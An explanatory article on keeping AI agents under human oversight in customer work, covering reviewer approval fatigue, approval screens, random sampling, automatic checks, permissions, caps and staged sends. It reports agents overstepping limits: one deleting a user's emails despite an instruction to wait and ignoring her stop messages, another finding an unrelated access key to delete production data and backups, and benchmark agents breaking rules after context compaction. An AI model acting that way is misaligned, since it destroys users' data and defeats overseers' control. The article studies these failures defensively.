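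| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A rule that required both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and the people with long sessions may have differed in other ways. But the drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

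Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of single requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous. But users who reject that many plans are presumably reading them.

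Many users had also found ways to avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. A company that sends its employees too many refunds to approve should expect similar shortcuts, such as approving the whole queue at once.

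### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement promoting it. The test also suited an automatic check because the danger was visible in the text of the command. A refund of the wrong €40 charge looks like a refund of the right one until someone opens the payment log, so a check that reads only the request would probably catch far fewer than 89 percent of such errors.

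The testers had less reason to care than most employees do, because they were not working on their own projects and faced no consequences for mistakes. A support employee knows the refund policy and may have to answer for a wrong payment, so the 13.6 percent could be too low for customer work. However, an employee who has approved refunds for three years may also pay less attention than a tester on her first day.

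Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and both figures exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

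The check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite its history. Similarly, a marketing manager who tells an agent to tidy up a customer segment has not agreed to delete the customers in it.

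Anthropic accepts that someone who reviews every action carefully may be worse off switching to the check. When it made the check the default for most subscribers in August, it still advised them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On October 22, it announced that the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published data cover only Claude Code, so they are little help in predicting how well the check will work on emails or purchases.

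### What repetition does to reviewers

Programmers also review the finished code that agents submit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 of these reviewers over several months and 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

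The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation, partly because the rise in approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, whereas better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the first half of 2025, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Reviews also took longer to arrive, a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which suggests a growing backlog.

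Some programmers say they have become less careful about approving an agent's requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One complained that permission requests defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People rarely overstate their own carelessness, so the respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

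If attention runs out, sending a reviewer more requests can let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions by coding agents. The imagined reviewer makes no mistakes on the first *C* requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − *C*))

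With *C* = 25, the reviewer reaches the floor at the 65th request. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent, and letting the rest run without review, reduced that to 42 percent. As Turan makes clear, the result follows from the assumed formula, which nobody has fitted to real people. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start. Still, the simulation shows that companies should check their own data to see whether errors get past reviewers more often late in a shift.

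### Reviewers outside programming

The catch rate was much higher in the experiment closest to office work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

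People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 percent of the seven errors, close to the 60 percent assumed in the refund example. They also refused about 6 percent of the actions the tasks required, twice the share assumed in that example. Some of the approvals counted as mistakes were probably deliberate, because 88 percent of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people stopped about 68 percent of the errors.

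In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The participants, who saw the same neutral descriptions as the first group, still approved those seven 46.1 percent of the time.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. Overall, this group stopped about 40 percent of excessive actions. Yan assigned some of its members separately after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. A manager who writes rules for an agent can settle the question in advance with a limit such as "never discount above 25 percent",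 whereas "ask me about large discounts" postpones the decision.

All three groups reported a high degree of control, including the one that stopped the fewest actions. Green (2021) describes the danger of such misplaced confidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in courts, welfare offices and other public services. He concludes that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms, and let agencies and their suppliers shift the blame to the employees who sign off. A company makes the same mistake if it connects an untested agent to its payment system because "someone approves every refund".

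Medicine provides evidence that reviewers can do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced one left it in. One error and six physicians prove little, but the result is consistent with the speech-recognition finding.

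*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that 100 clinicians at a Dutch-speaking institution, given model-written replies to patients' messages, started from a blank page in 42 percent of 919 cases. Where they did use the draft, more than half kept at most a tenth of its text. This doesn't prove that they caught every error, but it is hard to rewrite a reply without reading it. The clinicians also had advantages that a refund reviewer often lacks. They could compare the draft with what they knew about the patient, and they had to produce a finished text instead of clicking a button. Rewriting also takes time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit such drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

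Green's conclusion is therefore too broad for customer work, but his remedy fits it well. He wants a government agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A company can require the same evidence for its approval step before it adopts a language model.

Even good reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. An approval step makes this harder because it shows only the actions an agent proposes, so the reviewer never sees a refund that the agent should have proposed but didn't. Missing actions were the most common failure in the customer-service benchmark. To find them, the company needs to compare requests with the payment log in a separate check.

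### What the screen has to show

A reviewer can't catch an error if the screen hides it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices. The request is wrong only in combination with the user's instruction and an earlier step.

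The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which made 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description of the action** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| **The exact details of the action as well** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
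| **Also the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| **The same facts, organized around a stated consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, but after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so chance could explain it. Volunteers also seem to have decided about five seconds faster with the stated consequence than with the log. A company can be fairly confident about adding the instruction and the history, while stating the consequence is a promising idea that still needs testing.

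Hossain and colleagues built the last screen on four principles, which also apply to a campaign email. Suppose a manager at the subscription company tells an agent, "Offer €10 off to everyone who complained about the price in March. Leave out anyone who has opted out of marketing." The agent takes the names from support tickets, which don't record opt-outs, and requests approval to send the offer to 4,200 people. A plain request would read "Send 'Spring offer' to segment 'March price complaints'", and most managers would approve it.

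| Principle | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| **Restate the original intent** | Her own instruction, word for word, including the sentence about opt-outs |
| **Show the exact action** | The final text, the 4,200 addresses and the €10 code, taken from the campaign software and not from the agent's summary |
| **State the combined consequence** | "310 of the 4,200 recipients have opted out of marketing. The list came from support tickets." |
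| **Make every claim checkable** | A link to the 310 records and to the step that built the list, with a note if any opt-out data are missing |

The statement puts the fact beside the manager's rule and leaves her to judge whether the campaign breaks it. It has to come from the company's records, because an agent that forgot the opt-outs would probably leave them out of a statement it wrote itself. Even a statement from reliable software could be wrong, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people would notice.

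A general warning is no substitute for the original instruction. The researchers also built software to detect violations of a user's restrictions, and it found 86 percent of those that depended on earlier steps. When they removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it found 37.5 percent and raised three times as many false alarms. A manager would presumably get just as little help from a general warning such as "This campaign uses customer data, are you sure?"

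The volunteers probably looked harder than employees would, since half of the requests were unsafe. Even with the plainest screen, they stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one dangerous request. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the rarity of dangerous requests in Anthropic's experiment probably contributed. The new screen also failed on violations that ran through several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with either the log or the stated consequence.

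### Approving the plan instead of each message

Nobody can read 4,200 emails that differ only in the first name. The manager can read one plan, and since Claude Code's users reject plans so much more often than single requests, she is more likely to engage with it. The plan should show four things on one screen:

- the original instruction;
- the number of recipients, with the rule that selected them;
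- the exclusions, with the number of people each one removed;
- the largest amount the campaign can cost, here €42,000 if everyone uses the code.

Exclusions are easy to forget because the people they remove don't appear in the list. A manager can quickly see that "Opted out of marketing: 0 removed" is suspicious in a database of 100,000 customers.

Approval should apply only to the version of the plan the reviewer saw. If the agent then adds 600 recipients or changes the discount, the software should cancel the approval and ask again. Emails that stay within the approved plan can go out without further approval.

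Changes to customer records allow a similar approach. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent works without interruption, and the user reviews the actual changes at the end instead of approving a series of commands whose effects are hard to predict. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system succeeded as often as with the ordinary set-up and needed less of the user's attention. A company could let an agent relabel customers in a draft copy all day, then show an employee one summary saying, for example, that 1,900 labels changed, 1,400 of them from "satisfied" to "likely to cancel". This doesn't work for refunds or emails, because holding them back until evening would make customers wait.

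### Inspecting a random sample

The plan shows whether the rule makes sense, but not whether the model applied it correctly. For that, someone has to open individual records. If a share *e* of them is wrong, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one error with a probability of

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the records are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of containing at least one error, while a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance. If 1 percent are wrong, the chance with a sample of 60 falls to 45 percent, and it takes about 300 records to reach 95 percent.

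The formula gives the chance that the reviewer sees an error. If she recognizes a share *q* of the errors she sees, the same formula with *e* × *q* in place of *e* gives the chance that she notices one.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Chance of noticing an error in 60 records | Records needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 95.4% | 59 |
| **60%** | 83.9% | 99 |
| **13.6%** | 33.6% | 440 |

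A careless reviewer would therefore need to look at seven times as many records, which would probably make her even more careless. It makes more sense to put the customer's message next to each record and ask her a question she can answer from the message, such as "Did this customer complain about the price?"

The sample has to be random, because the first 60 names in an alphabetical list, or 60 examples the agent picked, may share a feature that makes them easier to label. As in the test before launch, the company should also sample the people the agent left out.

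The manager should decide beforehand what result will stop the campaign. Even if a sample of 60 contains no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 5 percent, or about 200 of the 4,200 recipients. That may be acceptable for a €10 discount, but not for a letter that closes accounts. If she finds an error, she should look for its cause before correcting that record, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

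### Time and authority to refuse

People in Yan's first group averaged about eight seconds on each action, while volunteers who saw the instruction, the history and the consequence took 33 seconds. At the slower pace, one person would need more than nine hours without a break to review 1,000 refunds. A company that assigns one employee to the job is therefore accepting that she will not read most of them.

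A company can reduce the number of requests, add reviewers or rotate them, as Yu and colleagues suggest. Based on Anthropic's data, 50 requests is a sensible first limit to try before a reviewer switches to other work, although the data don't show exactly where attention starts to fail. But a reviewer who has just rotated in may not know what a normal refund looks like.

Refusing must also be as easy as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, a tired employee will approve. She will also approve if her manager judges her by how many requests she clears in an hour. She needs permission to leave a case undecided and ask for any missing records. She shouldn't be blamed for an error she couldn't have found from the information on her screen.

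Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A reviewer who rejects a refund because the agent picked the wrong charge may want to stop only that payment. If she sees that the agent always refunds the latest charge, regardless of which one the customer disputed, she needs a button that stops all such refunds until someone fixes the cause. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. Software that offers to "always allow" refunds after the fiftieth approval would make a permanent rule out of approvals the reviewer gave because she was tired.

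### Inserting known errors

The company can measure its reviewers' catch rate the way Anthropic did, by slipping in requests that it knows to be wrong. For refunds, it would work like this:

1. A supervisor collects real past errors, such as a refund of the wrong charge, a second refund of the same charge or a payment to the wrong customer. A second person confirms that the screen contains enough information to find each one.
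2. The software inserts them into the ordinary queue at random times, perhaps one for every 50 real requests. It marks them internally so that no money moves if the reviewer approves them.
3. The supervisor counts how many each reviewer stops, separately for each type of error and for the early and late parts of a shift.
4. She also has a second person recheck a sample of refused requests, to see how many were correct.
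5. The reviewer learns about each missed error soon afterwards.

Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. If they discover the tests by accident, they may reasonably conclude that their employer is trying to trap them.

A handful of tests is too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate. Even with 30 inserted errors, a reviewer who stops 18 has a measured rate of 60 percent, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. That whole range is still above the 36 percent at which reviewing a €150 refund pays for itself. The company can pool results from several reviewers to judge the screen or the shift length, and it needs individual results only to find reviewers who need help.

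Yu and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, looking for long runs of approvals. These are hard to interpret. If 4 percent of refunds are wrong, a batch of 50 will contain no wrong refund 13 percent of the time, and a perfect reviewer would approve them all. A long run alone doesn't show that the reviewer is missing errors, but it is a reason to insert an error as a test.

Inserting errors may also improve reviewing, because people who occasionally find something have more reason to keep looking. If so, the measured detection rate holds only while the tests continue. The inserted errors also need to resemble those the agent currently makes. Otherwise, a reviewer who has learned to spot duplicate refunds, an error the agent used to make, may score well on the tests but miss a policy the agent has invented.

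### Letting an automatic check sort the queue

An automatic check can read every request without tiring, so it can choose which ones a person sees. Anthropic's check works in two passes. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and errs on the side of blocking. It blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6 percent of the 52 cases of real overreach. The second pass uses more reasoning to review whatever the first one flagged. It reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the share of overreach missed to 17 percent.

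The table applies these rates to 1,000 refunds, of which 40 are wrong. It assumes that a reviewer takes 33 seconds per request, catches 60 percent of the errors she sees and has the final say. A check on refunds would have different error rates, which the company would have to measure.

| | Refunds she reads | Time | Wrong refunds among them | Wrong refunds she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No automatic check** | 1,000 | 9.2 hours | 40 | 24 |
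| **Cautious first pass only** | 119 | 66 minutes | 37 | 22 |
| **Both passes** | 37 | 20 minutes | 33 | 20 |

The cautious pass saves eight hours and loses two of the 24 catches if her catch rate stays the same. But that rate would probably fall well below 60 percent if she had to read all 1,000. At 13.6 percent she would stop only five errors, so she could stop four times as many with a short queue that keeps her attentive. A company with a human reviewer behind the check is arguably better off with the first pass alone, because the second pass, which is meant to spare programmers interruptions, discards some real errors along with the false alarms.

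Sorting doesn't by itself make people stricter. In Yan's experiment, most of the actions the model passed to participants did go too far, and participants still approved nearly half of those that did. The screen should therefore give the reason for the flag, for example "The customer disputes the charge of March 3; this refund is for March 17", and show both payments below it. The company could also keep a flagged refund blocked unless the reviewer points to the record that clears it. Nobody seems to have tested that rule on customer work. It might lead reviewers to defer to the check, so the inserted errors should include correct refunds with a false flag.

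The check also needs sources independent of the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its check so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. A refund check should likewise read the payment log and the policy, not the agent's assurance that the customer is eligible.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that checks by a model can never replace people entirely, because only the user knows what she wanted and no model can recover what she left out of her instruction. They found that 15 of 21 agent products relied on human approval during the work in April 2026, and that none trusted a model alone. Anthropic has since changed its default, which weakens the argument from industry practice, but its check failed mostly at judging whether the user had agreed to the action, which is the problem the paper raises.

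A human reviewer should get cases where the instruction is ambiguous or a record is missing, plus a small random sample of the requests that the automated check let through. Without that sample, the company won't learn about the errors the check misses.

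## Limits that hold when nobody reviews

A company that removes the reviewer may put its rules in the prompt instead, such as "never offer more than €15" or "ask before you send". Models usually follow such rules, but when a model breaks one, the email still goes out because the sending software doesn't check emails against the prompt. Two people working outside marketing found this out in 2026.

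### An inbox and a database

In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her desktop computer. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

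Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction. She may not know the whole cause, because she had already deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find and thought she might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

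*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is founder Crane's account of an incident at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On April 24, the programming agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login failed. To fix the problem, the agent looked for an access key (a password for software) that would let it delete a storage volume, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the deletion in nine seconds, which also erased the backups.

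PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's configuration. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". The agent later listed the rules it had broken, though such accounts are weak evidence.

People arrived on a Saturday to pick up cars for which the rental businesses had no booking records. Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

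### Why a rule in the prompt can fail

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox case 100 times with an older open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the user's rule was missing from the summary. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so an agent can break a rule even when it has just read it.

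A small test can miss this problem. In one set of agent conversations, the best open model kept about 90 percent of such rules when it summarized 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), but only 36 percent at 100,000. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found the same problem in newer agents, which lost about one rule in three at the first compaction while their task scores barely changed. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A manager who checks only whether the campaign is finished would therefore not notice that the agent had lost the instruction about whom to leave out.

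Pressure to finish a task also makes agents more likely to break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a work rule, such as a requirement for a customer's consent. Making the agents more persistent raised violations in 21 of 24 combinations of model and rule position.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls rules that are only written in the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. She accepts that some rules, such as avoiding flattery, are too vague for anything firmer, but argues that a concrete rule needs a mechanism that works the same way every time. An instruction to be polite can therefore stay in the prompt, but the software that issues discount codes should enforce a €15 maximum.

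The discount workflow is safer than either agent in some respects. Its model step gets the whole prompt again for each customer, so there is no long conversation to compact, and it has no tools to search for an access key. But an agent working through thousands of customer records could lose a rule, as Yue's did, and an agent that can delete customer records may delete some while trying to fix something else. The two cases don't show how often either failure would happen in customer work.

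### Permissions and allowed labels

The most dependable limit is to give the agent no way to take the action at all.

| Job | The agent can | The agent has no permission to |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelling messages** | Read messages and write one field | Send emails or change other fields |
| **Refunds** | Read orders and return money to the card that paid | Pay a new card or close an account |
| **Campaigns** | Read segments and save a draft | Send the draft or edit the exclusion list |

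Each job needs its own access key, and no agent should be able to read another agent's key. Crane complained that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed but that the set-up screen didn't make the choice obvious. However, the project keys he describes limit only where a key works, not what its holder can do there. A company connecting an agent to its CRM should check that it can set both limits, because a key restricted to the marketing database could still let the agent delete every contact in it.

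The accountants' body ICAEW recommends access controls and segregation of duties for agents, much as for employees (*AI agents behaving badly*, 2026). Under that principle, an agent that issues refunds cannot raise its own refund limit. Outsiders can steer an agent through text it reads, such as a customer's email, so *AgentCap* (2026) checks permissions outside the model.

Some evidence from customer service suggests that firm limits help. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents on 50 airline support tasks, five times each. The booking software carried out any correctly formatted request, including those the airline's policy forbade. With GPT-4o-mini, 78 percent of failures left the records wrong without an error message. Adding four fixed rules that checked each change against the booking before it went through raised the success rate from 29.6 to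 42.0 percent. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers did not repeat that test. In a retail test where the software already blocked forbidden changes, the extra rules added little.

The four rules differed widely in how often their blocks were correct. All 161 blocks by the rule against ineligible cancellations were correct, compared with only 5 percent of another rule's blocks. A company therefore has to check what its limits block as well as what they let through. Reddy and colleagues also designed the rules so that if one crashed, the action went ahead. A company paying refunds should hold the refund instead, since a delayed refund usually costs less than a wrong one.

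Someone has to turn the written policy into such rules and keep them current. *NOMOS* (2026) tries to generate them from policy documents, but an employee would still have to confirm that the rules match what the company meant.

For a workflow with a single model step, the fixed list of labels provides much of the same protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes platforms that enforce the format of a model's output on the server instead of just asking for it. If "close account" isn't on the list, no message can lead the model to return it. The trigger should also match each label exactly. A rule that sends the discount to everyone whose label is not "other" would also send it to customers whose label is blank because the model call failed.

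### Caps and exclusion lists

A cap limits how much an agent can do within its permissions. Suppose the subscription company's agent normally pays 300 refunds a day averaging €40, or €12,000. A daily cap of €18,000 leaves room for a busy day and limits a runaway agent's refunds to one and a half times the normal daily amount.

A single limit is seldom enough. An agent that may refund up to €90 without approval could pay a €150 claim as two refunds of €75, so the company also needs a limit per charge and per customer. Two campaigns can each stay within budget but together send the same customer four discounts in a week, so a limit on discounts has to count across all workflows. Each campaign also needs a maximum number of recipients. If a segment normally holds about 4,000 people and the draft is addressed to 61,000, the software should block it.

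When the agent reaches a cap, the system should send further requests to an employee instead of dropping them. If the cause is legitimate, such as an outage that entitles thousands of customers to a refund, the employee can raise the cap for the day.

Capping the value of a discount code doesn't limit the discount the model can state in the email. If the model writes "€50 off" and the code gives €15, customers are misled even though the cap protected the company's money. The software should insert the discount code's actual value into the email, and the model should write only the text around it.

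The subscription company's exclusion lists protect customers who have opted out of marketing, had a recent death in the family, or are disputing a charge. An agent often can't identify these customers because the facts are in a record it hasn't seen. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built 60 office requests that posed this problem, including ones to contact people whose records were marked inactive. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke a rule in 95.3 percent of the risky cases. With general rules in the prompt, they still did so in 40.7 percent.

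The standard prompt made the test harder by telling the models to get things done without unnecessary questions. The remaining violations are easy to understand, because even with a rule against writing to inactive contacts, a model still has to identify which of three people named John Chen is inactive. Software that could consult the full records caught 267 of the 304 violations in the test with the standard prompt. Wu and Gong wrote both the test and the software, so the software would probably catch fewer violations in a company with messy records.

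The software should check the exclusion lists when it sends each message. If the company checks them only when it builds a segment on Monday, a customer who opts out on Tuesday will still get Wednesday's email. If a list is unavailable, the software should send nothing. An exclusion must also override any rule that permits the campaign. *Agentao* (2026), a system for controlling agents, similarly denies some actions before it checks the ordinary rules.

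Each do-not-contact list should specify which messages it blocks. A customer who has opted out of promotions should still get her refund confirmation, and one who is disputing a charge needs a reply but not a payment reminder for the same charge. As long as being on the list for bereaved customers doesn't also close their accounts, a model can safely add people to it, because someone added by mistake would miss only a few promotions, but only an employee should remove them.

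### Delays, duplicates and the log

A delay gives the company a chance to cancel an action before the customer sees it. Until the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but carried out the same deletion immediately if software requested it. It now allows 48 hours in both cases. If a company holds employees' emails in a queue so they can be cancelled, it should send its AI agents' emails through the same queue.

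A delay of an hour for a campaign, or ten minutes for an email reply, is useful only if problems can be caught during it. Software can compare the number of recipients with previous campaigns and alert a marketer if it is unusual. She must then be able to stop the send from wherever she is. Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone because all she could do there was send it another message. A proper stop control cancels the queue and withdraws the agent's permissions without involving the model, and the company should test this control before it is needed.

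Duplicate protection keeps a retry from repeating an action that already succeeded. Suppose an agent requests a refund and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. The usual remedy is to give each intended action a key, such as "refund-charge-1187". The payment system stores the key and, if it receives the same key again, returns the first result without issuing another refund.

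The key has to identify the charge being refunded. If the agent makes a new key for each attempt, the system will treat a retry as a new refund. If the key is based on the customer, date and amount, a customer who is owed refunds for two equal charges would get only one. For emails, a key made from the campaign's name and the customer's number is enough. *ToolFence* (2026) adds a limit on how often an agent may carry out an action during a task. A limit of one payment would have stopped the second checkout in the benchmark even if the agent had given it a new key.

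To find out afterwards what happened, the company needs a log that links the model's output to the trigger and the action.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Source** | Message 48210 from customer 7731 |
| **Model and prompt** | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompt version 14 |
| **Output** | "Wants to cancel" |
| **Trigger** | Rule 3, which sends the €15 offer |
| **Limits** | On no exclusion list; €8,415 of the €15,000 budget used |
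| **Action** | Email and code sent at 10:42, key "spring-offer-7731" |

With these entries, an employee can list everyone who received an offer because of prompt version 14. The software has to write the entries, since an agent may misreport what it did. The log should hold each message's number instead of its text, which may be sensitive. It should also be stored apart from the customer database. Crane could rebuild bookings only because payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails were kept elsewhere.

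### Sending to 500 customers first

Even with all these limits, a campaign can be wrong in a way nobody foresaw. A staged release reduces the damage by sending the campaign to a small group first and continuing only if the results are normal.

Suppose the company wants to write to 50,000 customers and starts with 500. If 0.2 percent normally unsubscribe after an email, it should expect one person in the group to do so. The chance that five or more would unsubscribe from a perfectly ordinary email is approximately

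1 − *e*⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.0037

or about 0.4 percent. The company can therefore set a rule to stop at five. It would halt about one good campaign in 270, which costs little more than a marketer's time to look into it.

The rule is much better at detecting disasters than moderate problems. The table adds a second stage of 5,000 customers that stops at 20, twice the ten an ordinary email would produce.

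| True unsubscribe rate | Chance of stopping at 500 | Chance of stopping at the next 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2% (normal)** | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| **0.4%** | 5% | 53% |
| **1%** | 56% | Nearly 100% |
| **2%** | 97% | Nearly 100% |

An email that doubles the unsubscribe rate would pass the first stage 95 percent of the time. If the second stage follows, the whole campaign would cause about 100 extra unsubscribes, which is tolerable. An email that leads 2 percent of recipients to unsubscribe would remove 1,000 customers from the mailing list if it reached everyone, but about ten if the company stops after the first group.

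The 500 must be a random sample of the people who will get the campaign, because some groups, such as long-standing customers, may be more patient than the rest. The company must also wait as long before counting unsubscribes as it did when it measured the 0.2 percent. If most people who unsubscribe do so within a day, a check after one hour will find almost none of them. Too few unsubscribes can also be a warning. If 5,000 emails produce none when ten are normal, the link is probably broken or the emails haven't arrived.

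Unsubscribes don't reveal every kind of harm. An email that promises €50 by mistake won't make people unsubscribe, so the company should also watch replies, complaints and the use of discount codes. Each additional measure needs its own stop rule and adds some false alarms. A small group can also miss rare errors. If one recipient in 1,000 is recently bereaved and missing from the exclusion list, a group of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing none of them, but the full campaign will reach about 50.

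Some harm appears only after people have stopped checking for it. Customers who dislike an email may delete it and then cancel at their next renewal. A company would detect this only by comparing them over several months with customers who weren't sent the email.

### After a bad send

Suppose a campaign email promises €50 off, but the code gives only €15. By the time someone notices, 1,800 customers have received the email and nine have complained.

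1. **Stop.** An employee cancels the remaining emails and switches off the trigger. She also withdraws the agent's permission to send, because telling it to stop may not work.
2. **Route to people.** Replies about the offer go to support staff, who need to know what happened before customers start asking. Otherwise the support agent may read the mistaken email and confirm the €50, as the agent at Who Gives A Crap appears to have done with a wrong price.
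3. **Count those affected.** The log gives the 1,800 who received the email, not just the nine who complained. The company should also look for other campaigns that used the same prompt or reference file.
4. **Correct the records.** This includes labels, discount entries and follow-up emails already scheduled for the same people. Restoring an old copy of the database can create new errors. At PocketOS, the restored copy lacked some new customers whom the payment system was still billing.
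5. **Tell the customers.** A person writes a short correction with the true amount and what the customer can do. It goes to everyone who received the mistake, including those who haven't noticed. If the mistake was a promotion to people who had opted out, the correction should contain no offer, and for bereaved customers a personal letter may be better.
6. **Honour or retract the promise.** Paying the missing €35 to all 1,800 would cost €63,000, but if a fifth of them use the offer, the cost is €12,600.

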